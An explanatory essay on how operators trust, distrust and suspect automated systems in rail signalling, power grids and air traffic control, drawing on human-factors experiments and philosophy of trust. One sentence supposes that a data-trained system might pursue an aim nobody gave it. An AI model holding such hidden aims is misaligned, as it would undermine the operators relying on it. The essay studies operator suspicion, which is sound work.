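# Trust and distrust in automated systems that control critical infrastructure

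## What does it mean to trust or distrust a machine that runs an essential service?

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, rail and air traffic control, whose failure would quickly endanger many people or stop essential services. Machines do much of the work in these systems, usually while a human operator watches. Since at least the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have asked how much operators trust these machines and how much they should. Excessive trust has contributed to accidents, while operators who trusted useful equipment too little have left it unused.

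A railway signaller in a British control centre, for example, watches screens that show the trains in her area. Software called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) holds the day's timetable and sets the route ahead of each train as it approaches. When two trains are converging on a junction and one is late, ARS uses an algorithm that compares their positions and delays to choose which goes first, but it doesn't show in advance which route it will set. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes the signaller's options. She can wait to see what ARS does, set the route herself before it acts, or disable it over that stretch of track and leave it running elsewhere. She can also turn it off entirely, though signallers rarely do so outside extreme disruption. A wrong choice will probably delay some passengers by a few minutes. It should not cause a collision, because a separate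 mechanism, the interlocking, blocks any route that would let a second train into an occupied section of track.

### Who does what

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson applied this scheme to rail signalling in *Impact of Automation*. Under manual control, the equipment locates and identifies each train and checks that a route is safe, while the signaller checks the train's path, its timing and any conflicts, decides which train goes first, and sets the route. A middle option, "auto-routes", sends every train that reaches a given point along one fixed path until the signaller cancels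 it. In normal running, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) does all the tasks listed for manual control, and the signaller instead watches ARS and judges when to step in. This illustrates Parasuraman and colleagues' point that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it.

For most purposes a coarser division will do, according to how much authority the machine has.

Some machines only provide information and leave people to act on it. Air traffic control centres, for example, run a program called Short Term Conflict Alert, which uses surveillance data to warn controllers that two aircraft may be about to come too close. According to SKYbrary's *Safety Nets*, such ground-based systems give up to two minutes' warning, and the controller must then assess the situation at once and act. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European body for modernising air traffic management,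 it is difficult to design the program to keep false alerts to a minimum while still warning of real conflicts in time.

Other machines recommend actions to a human operator. TenneT, which runs a high-voltage grid, has put a tool called GridOptions into its control room to help with congestion, the overloading of lines that can start a cascade of failures. Its developers report in *GridOptions Tool* that the plans it generates improve significantly on the strategies operators already knew. The tool presents several plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the operator chooses one and carries it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason for offering several. An operator given a single answer can only accept or reject it, while comparing options keeps her own expertise in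 use, which should make both blind acceptance and blind rejection less likely.

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) acts under a signaller's supervision but does not need approval to set a route. The signaller can control it only by setting a route before it does or by switching it off.

Some machines act too fast for anyone to intervene. A protective relay on a power line measures quantities such as current and voltage, compares them with set thresholds and, when it detects a fault, trips a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, as IEEE's *Power System Protection* describes. The encyclopedia entry *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* gives the usual limit for a high-speed relay as 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of a 60-hertz supply. The operator learns of the trip only afterwards, so people have to decide how much to trust the relay beforehand, when they choose its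 thresholds and test it.

Power grid relays don't meet a popular rule for newer systems. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) argues that more AI autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Nobody can interrupt a relay in 50 milliseconds, yet grids depend on relays. The plausible reason is that engineers can write down a relay's rule and check it in advance, which is much harder with a system that has learned its behaviour from data.

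These categories describe the equipment better than they predict how people use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex plants, agree with another researcher that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in real systems. Two signallers with the same software and the same powers can work quite differently, and trust is one possible reason.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

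Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to miss the automation's failures. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would help, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause. In some paper mills, for instance, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See used both cases to introduce their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*.

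Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the system work or acting on its output. Trust and reliance usually go together, but Lee and See place several steps between them. A person's beliefs about the machine shape her trust, her trust shapes whether she intends to rely on it, and she acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and her confidence in her own skill also influence this process.

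An operator may rely on a system she distrusts. Suppose the signaller thinks ARS handles late trains badly. When a dozen trains are late and two telephones are ringing, she may still leave it on because she cannot set every route by hand. Balfe and colleagues cite experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to unreliable automation once they could no longer cope manually. Overload can also lead operators to abandon automation. Balfe and colleagues note that if the software's choices create extra trouble for an operator who is already stretched, she becomes more likely to stop using it. This fits the fact that signallers who turn ARS off completely mostly do so in extreme disruption. An operator may also trust a system fully yet have no time to engage it.

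Records of use are poor evidence of trust. If automatic route setting (ARS) set every route for an hour, the signaller may have trusted it or may have been too busy to do anything else. Interventions are just as ambiguous. Balfe and colleagues count them as disuse, which seems too broad, since a signaller who steps in because ARS is about to hold the wrong train has not rejected useful help.

### How well trust fits the machine

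Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above the system's capability, and it tends to lead to misuse. The opposite error is trust below capability, which Lee and See call "distrust". The word used here is "undertrust", which is better because it leaves "distrust" free to mean the expectation that a system will fail or do harm, whether or not that expectation is justified. By Lee and See's definition, a person who rightly expects a bad system to fail does not distrust it, because her trust is low but well calibrated. Most people would call that distrust in ordinary speech, and some of the most important cases are of this kind.

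Good calibration on average is not enough, because trust can still be too low in some conditions and too high in others. In an invented example, ARS picks the better order of trains 99% of the time when the timetable holds, 90% when a few trains are late, and 60% after a major equipment failure. If the three conditions are equally common, it is right 83% of the time on average. A signaller who always expects 83% is right about the average, but she undertrusts ARS by 16 percentage points when the timetable holds and overtrusts it by 23 after a major failure, when a mistake probably does the most harm.

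Her colleague does notice the difference between conditions, and expects 86, 83 and 80. He has the order right, but his trust varies by only six points while capability varies by 39. Lee and See call this poor resolution, where resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability.

Functional specificity is how much a signaller's trust varies between the system's different tasks. If it is high, she may trust ARS to route punctual trains but doubt its handling of late ones, whereas if it is low, she has one opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity is how closely her trust follows changes over time. If it is high, her trust falls as soon as conditions become harder for the software and recovers when they improve. If it is low, her trust follows only long-run changes, so she may rely on ARS this evening because it has worked well over the past month.

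People can manage at least the functional kind. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Whether this carries over to a control room depends on what operators can see and control. A signaller who cannot tell what ARS is about to do will struggle to work out which part of it went wrong. She can act on a specific doubt because she can disable ARS over one section. With only a single on-off switch, she would have to treat a system with good and bad parts as wholly good or wholly bad.

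### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that trust should rest on into three categories: performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliable and predictable the system is, and how well it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people use it for that purpose. The signaller draws on performance when she recalls that ARS has handled this junction well for years. She draws on process when she knows how it ranks late trains and can see that the ranking makes sense tonight. Balfe and colleagues studied working signallers and found that understanding of the automation, rather than its reliability, was the strongest dimension of trust.

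People can form a view of a machine's purpose before they judge its performance, because a new system has no record. With one another, they often do the reverse. When ARS was introduced at the Three Bridges Rail Operations Centre, Railway Gazette reported a statement from Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, that it would improve train performance and reduce signallers' workload and possible errors. On the first morning, a signaller had little more than that statement and her training to go on. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose started out with a high level of faith in it.

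Purpose is also the weakest point in the comparison with trust between people, because a route-setting program has no loyalty or goodwill. Lee and See argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so a question about its purpose is a question about theirs. They add that people may attribute motives to the machine itself, especially as it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

Suspicion, a state that combines uncertainty, active thought and the perception of possible malintent, is mainly about purpose, so a good record may do little to settle it. The signaller might suspect her managers of installing ARS to collect a case for cutting her post. Every smooth shift would be as consistent with that suspicion as with the official account. Similarly, if an intruder has altered a relay's settings so that it will trip on one chosen day, it will work faultlessly on all the days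 before. Performance is evidence about purpose only if a hostile purpose would have changed the system's behaviour by now, and a competent adversary would try to make sure that it had not.

Performance can still affect how people judge a system's purpose, though. Lee and See accept that people infer process from performance, and intent from process. If a system keeps failing in ways that benefit its vendor, people have grounds to make that inference. But Lee and See also cite research on organisations in which efforts to demonstrate reliability could fail to build trust when the underlying concern was about values. An operator worried about purpose needs to know who built the system, who can change it and what they stand to gain, and she can't learn this from an uptime figure.

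### What automation leaves for people to do

All of this assumes that operators can judge the machine and take over from it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that automation would leave them able to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to remove them, so he automates what he can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

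Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator changes the state of a plant in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the plant swings around its target. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Because something has already gone wrong, the takeover also requires more skill than usual.

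Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good standard for checking those decisions, and Bainbridge calls this task impossible.

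She held that when a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her argument applies where an operator has time to act and the design relies on them to do so.

The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) identifies some of the same problems in automatic train operation. It describes roles moving towards supervisory monitoring, with more exposure to underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill. But in a Dutch simulation study that it covers, traffic and network controllers had more work, because information from the automatic trains did not match their existing traffic management systems and procedures.

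Other evidence is more favourable to automation. Balfe and colleagues had expert signallers work a simulator at three levels of automation. The signallers reported less workload as the level rose, in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between them under automatic route setting (ARS). These results count against any simple claim that automation makes difficult moments harder. They do not test Bainbridge's point about practice, since the participants were already experts and a simulator session cannot show what a person loses over ten years of watching. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and thought the most successful systems, which hardly ever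 need a person, might require the greatest investment in training.

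## What happens when operators suspect that a machine is working against them?

Suppose that Automatic Route Setting (ARS) holds a punctual express at a junction for the third evening in a row and lets a late freight train through. The signaller may conclude that the software is bad at this junction. If she starts to wonder whether somebody wants it to behave like this, she might suspect the designers of ranking freight above passengers without telling anyone, her employer of using the software to count how often she intervenes, the vendor of hoping for complaints that lead to a paid upgrade, or an intruder of altering the timetable data. If the software had learned its behaviour from data, she might even wonder whether it had picked up an aim that nobody gave it.

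Each suspicion needs its own check. The operator could answer her question about the designers by reading the ranking rules, and an engineer could look for an intruder by comparing the timetable data with a clean copy. Neither check would show what her employer does with the figures. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lists the developer, the organisation using the technology and a hacker as agents whom a user might suspect. It describes a suspicious user as asking whether such an agent is manipulating the technology in a way that conflicts with her interests. An employer could do that without intending sabotage or wanting any train to run late.

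### Can anyone distrust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that the signaller can find ARS unreliable but cannot distrust it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust, which she defined as reliance on another's good will, from mere reliance. If somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go will still buy there, and they may count on a new security guard to frighten poisoners off. They are then relying on other people's fear rather than their good will.

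Baier's best-known example concerns Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had depended only on his habits. A route-setting program such as ARS behaves regularly but has no good will. By Baier's test, a signaller can be disappointed when ARS holds the wrong train, but ARS has not let her down or betrayed her.

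*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many later philosophers have conflated trust with loyalty. It reserves betrayal for relationships that depend on loyalty. A climber who drops his partner's rope fails him, while an author who promises a paper to one journal and sends it to a rival may betray the editor. On a power grid, an engineer who forgets to test a relay fails the operators, and one who sells its passwords betrays them, but the relay itself does neither.

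Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, thought that good will was the wrong test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that trust differs from reliance because the trusted person has a commitment. Under her 2014 definition, quoted in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, I distrust someone when I believe she has a commitment to do something and I don't rely on her to meet it. The University of St Andrews illustrates the idea with a table. I don't rely on my table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say that I distrust it, because it has no commitment to tell the time.

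This has an odd result for control rooms. In one of Hawley's examples, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that no law applies. Neither has promised to spare the other, so neither can trust or distrust the other on that point, however confident their predictions. An intruder in a grid's control network is in much the same position. The operator may be certain that he will black out a city, but on Hawley's account she does not distrust him, because he has no commitment to her that she could doubt. The study of infrastructure needs the broader sense of distrust, as an expectation of failure or harm, which does cover him.

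Hawley's account faces a second difficulty because it makes non-reliance part of distrust. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* gives the example of Hilary, who knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas but buys from a local shop to support local business. She neither relies on the retailer nor distrusts it. The paper therefore adds a condition that the person must hold back because of doubts about whether the other can be relied on. This gives the right result for a signaller who sets routes by hand to keep in practice, and not because of any doubts about ARS. It does not help with the overloaded signaller who leaves ARS running although she expects it to go wrong, since she still relies on it. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* accounts for her case better by separating the attitude of distrust from the act of relying. A climber in trouble may grab the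 hand of a partner he doesn't trust because there is nothing else to hold.

The usual reply to both Baier and Hawley is that people can distrust whoever acts through the machine. A vendor has signed a contract and an employer has duties to its staff, so operators can doubt whether either will keep its commitments. Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to them. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepts that her arguments put the burden of proof on those who defend trust in groups, but argues that an account based on commitments can meet it. If he is right, a signaller can distrust the company that sold ARS as well as any individual in it.

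This reply seems sound, and it is useful in practice because the signaller can ask the vendor to explain the software and hold the vendor to its contract, whereas she can only test the software itself or stop using it. The reply leaves open the case in which the machine itself intends harm and nobody behind it does. Neither Baier's account nor Hawley's depends on what an agent is made of, so a machine capable of good will or of taking on a commitment might be something one can trust or distrust, though a program that ranks trains by their delay is not a plausible candidate.

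### Suspicion is an unsettled state

Psychologists have tried to define the state operators are in when they become suspicious. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) draws on research in fields from marketing to neurology and defines suspicion as uncertainty, active thought and perceived malintent occurring at once. The term "state-level" refers to a passing condition rather than a suspicious temperament.

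The signaller's case shows why all three have to occur together. If she is puzzled by the held express and is working through the causes, but never considers hostile intent, she is troubleshooting. If she thinks of an intruder but gives the idea no further attention, she has at most a vague unease. If she has concluded that the vendor rigged the software, she is no longer uncertain and has only settled distrust.

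According to Calhoun and colleagues, a suspicious user suspends judgement while gathering evidence, and may end up either trusting or distrusting the technology. Bobko and colleagues hold that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. If the system holds an express train, a signaller who already distrusts the vendor is therefore more likely to treat the delay as a clue that the system may be working against her.

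The Suspicion Propensity Index, a questionnaire on temperament that Calhoun and colleagues print in full, also distinguishes suspicion from certainty. It describes eleven everyday situations and asks people how well each of four reactions fits them. In one situation, a computer runs slower than normal during a search. The trusting reaction is to keep working. The two suspicious reactions are to try to think of reasons for the slowness and to worry that someone is hacking in. The fourth is to be certain that something is very wrong and shut the computer down at once, which the index classes as paranoia because the person has no grounds for certainty. In a control room, however, there may be excellent grounds. An engineer who finds that somebody has changed a relay's settings can be certain that something is wrong without being paranoid.

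To measure suspicion as a passing state, Bobko and Odle-Dusseau collected statements from earlier research, interviewed five students about times when a computer had made them suspicious, and tried a first version on 52 bank employees. The resulting questionnaire has 20 statements, each about uncertainty, thinking, malintent or suspicion in general. A person's overall score is the average of their responses to all 20.

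An average score cannot show that the three components of suspicion occurred together. In one version, people rate six statements on malintent, five on uncertainty, four on thinking and five on general suspicion, each from 1 to 7. A user who finds a machine baffling and thinks hard about it but sees no ill will might score 7 on uncertainty and thinking, 1 on malintent and 4 on general suspicion, for an average of 4.45. Another who is sure of sabotage and has stopped wondering might score 7 on malintent and general suspicion and 1 on the rest, for an average of 4.3. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, but neither user meets Bobko and colleagues' definition of suspicion. Such extreme cases are probably rare, since people who score high on one component tend to score high on the others. But a high score in the experiments may still reflect confusion or settled distrust.

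### A route adviser that enemies might have hacked

Calhoun and colleagues report an experiment with 261 psychology students at a university in the American Midwest. Each student directed a military convoy through a city in a task called Convoy Leader. A map showed three routes, the sites of earlier roadside bombs and areas of recent hostile activity. Figures below the map gave traffic, distance, fuel and road quality. A computer adviser, the Automated Route Management System, recommended a route by voice and text. The student then chose a route and learned at once whether it was the best route, a pass or a fail. Each student completed two practice rounds and six that counted.

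During training, the researchers warned every student that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser and made it unreliable. They then randomly assigned each student to one of three advisers. One always recommended the best route, and another always recommended the worst. Over the six rounds, the third recommended the best route twice, a middling route twice and the worst route twice.

The researchers also varied mental load. Some students had all the time they wanted. Others had to work out the fuel needs by hand or choose within 15 seconds, and some had to do both. Each student filled in the suspicion scale only once, after the first, third or last of the rounds that counted, because asking repeatedly might have made them suspicious.

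Students whose adviser always gave bad advice were the most suspicious, those whose adviser always gave good advice were the least, and the mixed group generally fell between them. The researchers had expected the mixed adviser to arouse the most suspicion, reasoning that suspicion requires uncertainty and that a machine that is always wrong is at least predictable. The quality of the adviser accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall suspicion, 11% in perceived malintent and 4% in uncertainty. It had no significant effect on how much students thought about the adviser or on their responses to the statements about suspicion in general.

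Calhoun and colleagues infer that the quality of a machine's performance matters more than its consistency. There may be a simpler reason why malintent responded most. An adviser that picked among three routes at random would choose the best, the middling and the worst about twice each in six rounds, just as the mixed adviser did. It would choose the worst route six times running about once in 729 attempts. To choose the worst route consistently, an adviser must rank the routes correctly and then reverse the order. A programming error could cause that, but students who had just heard about enemy agents had reason to suspect sabotage. This cannot be the whole explanation, since about a third of them answered after only one round that counted, when they had seen little of the pattern.

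Alternatively, many students with the always-bad adviser may have made up their minds. They scored high on malintent but thought about the adviser no more than the other students did, which looks closer to distrust than to suspicion as Bobko and colleagues define it.

Suspicion generally fell as mental load rose. Load accounted for about 3% of the variation in the overall score and in thinking about the adviser, and 2% in general suspicion. The report is inconsistent on malintent. According to its discussion, load lowered it, but the results show no significant effect. Going by the results, busy students thought less about the adviser without clearly becoming less wary of its intentions. If the same holds in a control room, a signaller is less likely to puzzle over an oddity during a disruption, and an intruder could time an attack for such a moment. An effect of 3% is too small to support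 much stronger conclusions.

Students who were more trusting by temperament also reported slightly less suspicion, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.21. Load did not appear to alter the influence of either temperament or the quality of the advice.

The students were about 20 years old on average, had never seen the task before and had nothing at stake beyond course credit and a chance of a gift card. A professional who has used one system for ten years can judge an evening of poor performance against its long record, and may already have an opinion of the vendor. Since every student heard the warning, the experiment can't show how much suspicion the warning caused, or whether bad advice alone would have made anyone suspect an enemy. The researchers also didn't test whether suspicion helped. They used the students' route scores to check that the different advisers had an effect, and their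 hypotheses were all about what makes suspicion rise or fall.

### How suspicion spreads and fades

One operator's suspicion may affect the rest of a control room crew. Calhoun and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 31 participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. The participants became more suspicious after discussing the videos as a group, particularly when a member working secretly for the researchers voiced suspicion. The effects were large, but the sample was small and the participants were judging people rather than machines. A signaller who says aloud that ARS is working against the express trains would plausibly have a similar effect on her colleagues, though this is a guess.

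Suspicion may also fade, because gathering clues and weighing explanations takes effort. Preliminary findings from another study in the same programme, with about 370 participants, showed suspicion rising, levelling off and then declining. If operators follow the same pattern, a slow attack has an advantage over a quick one, because the people who first noticed something odd may have stopped looking.

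Barelka, Bobko and Wesselmann (2023), in *Enhancing the understanding of suspicion development across time*, tracked suspicion of human and virtual teammates in two experiments. Participants were more suspicious of teammates who behaved unexpectedly, and the size of the increase depended on the participant's impulsiveness and on whether the goal was social or performance-related. When the researchers introduced suspicious cues and then removed them, they also found a contrast effect, in which people's suspicion at one point depended on what had come before. An operator's reaction to an odd event may therefore depend partly on how strange the previous hour was.

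The same three researchers had earlier predicted, in a plan that Calhoun and colleagues list, that suspicion would rise with the size of a discrepancy and then fall. That would make sense if people faced with a large enough discrepancy stop wondering and reach a conclusion. But the effect they reported in 2023 was positive, and Convoy Leader showed no fall either, since the worst adviser aroused the most suspicion.

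### Does suspicion help operators deal with an attack?

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) came closer to working conditions by putting 32 US Air Force officers through eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated aid, the Sentinel, alerted the officers to some cyberattacks but not others, and sometimes gave an alert when there was no attack. The researchers note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems.

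Higher suspicion was associated with worse performance, measured by how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took. When an attack came without an alert, officers grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely: 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. When the Sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable.

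These percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, which is the total if 32 officers each faced two missions of each kind. With so few responses, the true rate of over-reliance could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. That range assumes every response is independent, but responses from the same officer are not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

An attack without an alert makes officers suspicious and is also hard to handle, so the correlation between suspicion and worse results does not show that suspicion makes operators worse or that training should remove it. The invented figures below show how suspicion could help in every situation and still be correlated with worse results overall.

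| Situation | Good responses from unsuspicious officers | Good responses from suspicious officers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 76 of 80 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Attack without an alert | 8 of 20 (40%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Both together | 84 of 100 (84%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

In this example, suspicious officers do better than their colleagues against false alarms and much better against real attacks. They look worse overall only because most of them faced real attacks. The actual figures may be very different, and a correlation across all the missions cannot show whether suspicion helped or did harm.

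One finding suggests that the officers' suspicion was of some use, because it rose when an attack and an alert came together but not with an alert alone. Gay explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, that an alert can prompt a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion. An officer who searched after a false alarm presumably found nothing wrong and carried on, so suspicion at least followed the evidence. A little more doubt might also have helped in the 21.9% of responses that showed over-reliance.

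Response time is harder to interpret. In the article, suspicious officers responded more slowly, but the dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means they responded faster. Perhaps the dissertation gave quicker responses higher scores, which would make the two findings agree. Both accounts link suspicion to response time, and Gay thinks suspicion may affect performance through it.

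Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in research on trust. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) found that low-performing teams operating a remotely piloted aircraft trusted their autonomous teammate less. Low trust may have hurt those teams' performance, or poor results may have lowered their trust. A person simulated the autonomous teammate, so the study offers little evidence of how people would treat an AI agent they had grounds to suspect.

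A better test would give officers the same attack and vary only their suspicion, for instance by telling a random half that someone had recently tampered with similar vehicles. If the warned officers found more attacks without mishandling more false alarms, their suspicion would have been worth the extra time it took. Everyone in Convoy Leader received the warning, while Gay and colleagues varied the attacks and alerts and measured the resulting suspicion.

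SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a follow-up at the University of Virginia in which pilots had to choose how to recover a drone after a simulated cyberattack. It recommends teaching pilots to keep an appropriate level of suspicion throughout a mission, even when no alert has come, and not to follow the system's recommendations blindly. This is reasonable advice, because only a person can catch the attacks that an alarm misses. But it doesn't settle how much suspicion is appropriate, which must depend on the time available. A grid operator with ten minutes before a line overheats has time to check whether a reading is genuine. A controller with two minutes to separate two aircraft may do better to act on the warning first and check afterwards whether somebody faked it.

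## Do operators use automated controls only as far as they trust them?

On most shifts, operators only have to judge whether the equipment will do its job, because they have no reason to suspect sabotage. Researchers have long assumed that this judgement largely decides whether operators use the equipment. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Neville Moray and his colleagues ran on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Later researchers rebuilt the simulation and got partly different results. Studies of working signallers and air traffic controllers also suggest that professionals rely on automated systems for reasons that did not apply to the students who ran the simulated plant.

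### The simulated milk plant

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. If the milk leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C, a valve directs it to the output vat. Cooler milk goes back to the main vat, and hotter milk is burned and wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes the version that Lee rebuilt at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The operator sets the steam for the heater by hand but can run the pump manually or automatically. In manual mode she types in a target flow rate, and in automatic mode the pump matches the flow of milk into the plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an earlier version with two pumps and a heater, each with a manual and an automatic setting. Since the operator can change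 modes, researchers can compare how much she uses a controller with how much she says she trusts it.

The researchers then introduce faults. In the design that Jieun Lee copied from the 1990s, the pump could deliver exactly what the operator requested, 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The flow-rate display could be accurate or have the same two kinds of error. Combining the three kinds of pump with the three kinds of display gave nine plants, and each participant ran all nine.

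These faults can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the operator asks for 20 litres a second. If only the pump has the constant error, it delivers 22 litres and the display correctly shows 22. If only the display has the error, the pump delivers 20 litres, but the display also shows 22. The operator would have to watch the level of the main vat to find out which part was wrong.

### How trust falls and recovers

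John Lee ran four experiments with the plant for his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (University of Illinois, 1992). In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected operators' trust over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. Operators may have learned to allow for a fault that kept recurring.

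A simple invented model shows how one fault can affect several later trials. Suppose an operator's trust after each run is 70% of her previous trust plus 30% of the pump's score for that run, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The pump normally scores 80, and her trust starts at 80 too. After one bad run in which the pump scores 20, her trust falls to 62. Over the next three good runs it rises to 67, 71 and 74. An experimenter who stopped there would report that trust had not recovered, although it was still rising toward 80.

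This may partly explain why studies disagree about recovery. Jieun Lee cites research on automated driving in which trust recovered fully once drivers had more experience with the system. Recovery also appears to depend on the severity of the fault and people's knowledge of it. The invented model treats good and bad runs alike, but *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* concludes from earlier research that failures change trust much more than successes do.

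### Why self-confidence matters as well

An operator deciding whether to let the automation run the pump also has to consider how well she could run it herself. John Lee's second experiment therefore measured both trust in the automatic controllers and self-confidence in manual control, which together corresponded to how operators divided the work. According to Balfe and colleagues, research with the plant confirmed that people are more likely to work by hand when they are more confident in their own abilities than in the automation.

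The difference between the two ratings can therefore predict choices that trust alone cannot. For example, two operators might both rate their trust in the pump at 60 out of 100, while one rates her own skill at 80 and the other at 40. Trust alone predicts that they will behave alike. Trust minus self-confidence is −20 for the first operator and +20 for the second, which suggests that the first will work by hand and the second will use the automatic pump.

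This difference can grow even when trust falls. If a disturbance lowers the second operator's trust from 60 to 45 and her self-confidence from 40 to 20, the difference grows from 20 points to 25, so she has more reason to use the pump even though she trusts it less.

John Lee used a time-series model to predict operators' use of the three automatic controllers from their trust, their self-confidence and their earlier use. The model also included a bias for each operator towards manual or automatic control. In the third experiment, these biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the controllers, but these figures don't show how much of the variation is due to trust and self-confidence, because habit and personal bias also contribute to the prediction. For example, an operator who leaves a pump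 on automatic all day is easy to predict from her earlier use.

Operators also switched more readily from automatic to manual control than from manual to automatic. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) studied what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators took over by hand when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when a disturbance made manual control difficult. The others stayed with manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Effort cannot explain this, since engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command.

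This qualifies the finding, mentioned earlier, that people in the plant turned to unreliable automation once they could no longer cope. Although some evidently did, many did not. An operator may stay confident in her own skill because she blames the disturbance for her poor results. She may also be reluctant to hand over control during an emergency she does not understand.

### Harmless errors and the spread of distrust

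In two experiments reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

An operator can still learn something from a harmless error. If she asks for 20 litres and gets 22, she learns that the pump does not deliver the amount she requests, and the same fault might matter on another day. Her loss of trust is reasonable if small errors make serious ones more likely. It is harder to justify once she knows that the error is constant, because she can ask for about 18 litres and get 20. Balfe and colleagues add that operators in these experiments became less sensitive to errors as the errors grew larger, so a trivial fault may reduce trust more than it should compared with a serious one.

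Operators who lost trust in one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of the same component less, but they did not lose trust in an independent component of the plant or in other systems. This fits the earlier evidence on independent controllers. In a signalling centre, doubts about how ARS handles late trains might still spread to its handling of punctual ones, because a single program does both.

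In these experiments, operators' use of the automation closely followed their trust in it. They rejected automation they distrusted, preferring to do the work by hand, and monitored it less when they trusted it more. John Lee's fourth experiment also found that operators checked untrusted automation more often. An operator who doubts a controller can therefore leave it on and monitor it more closely.

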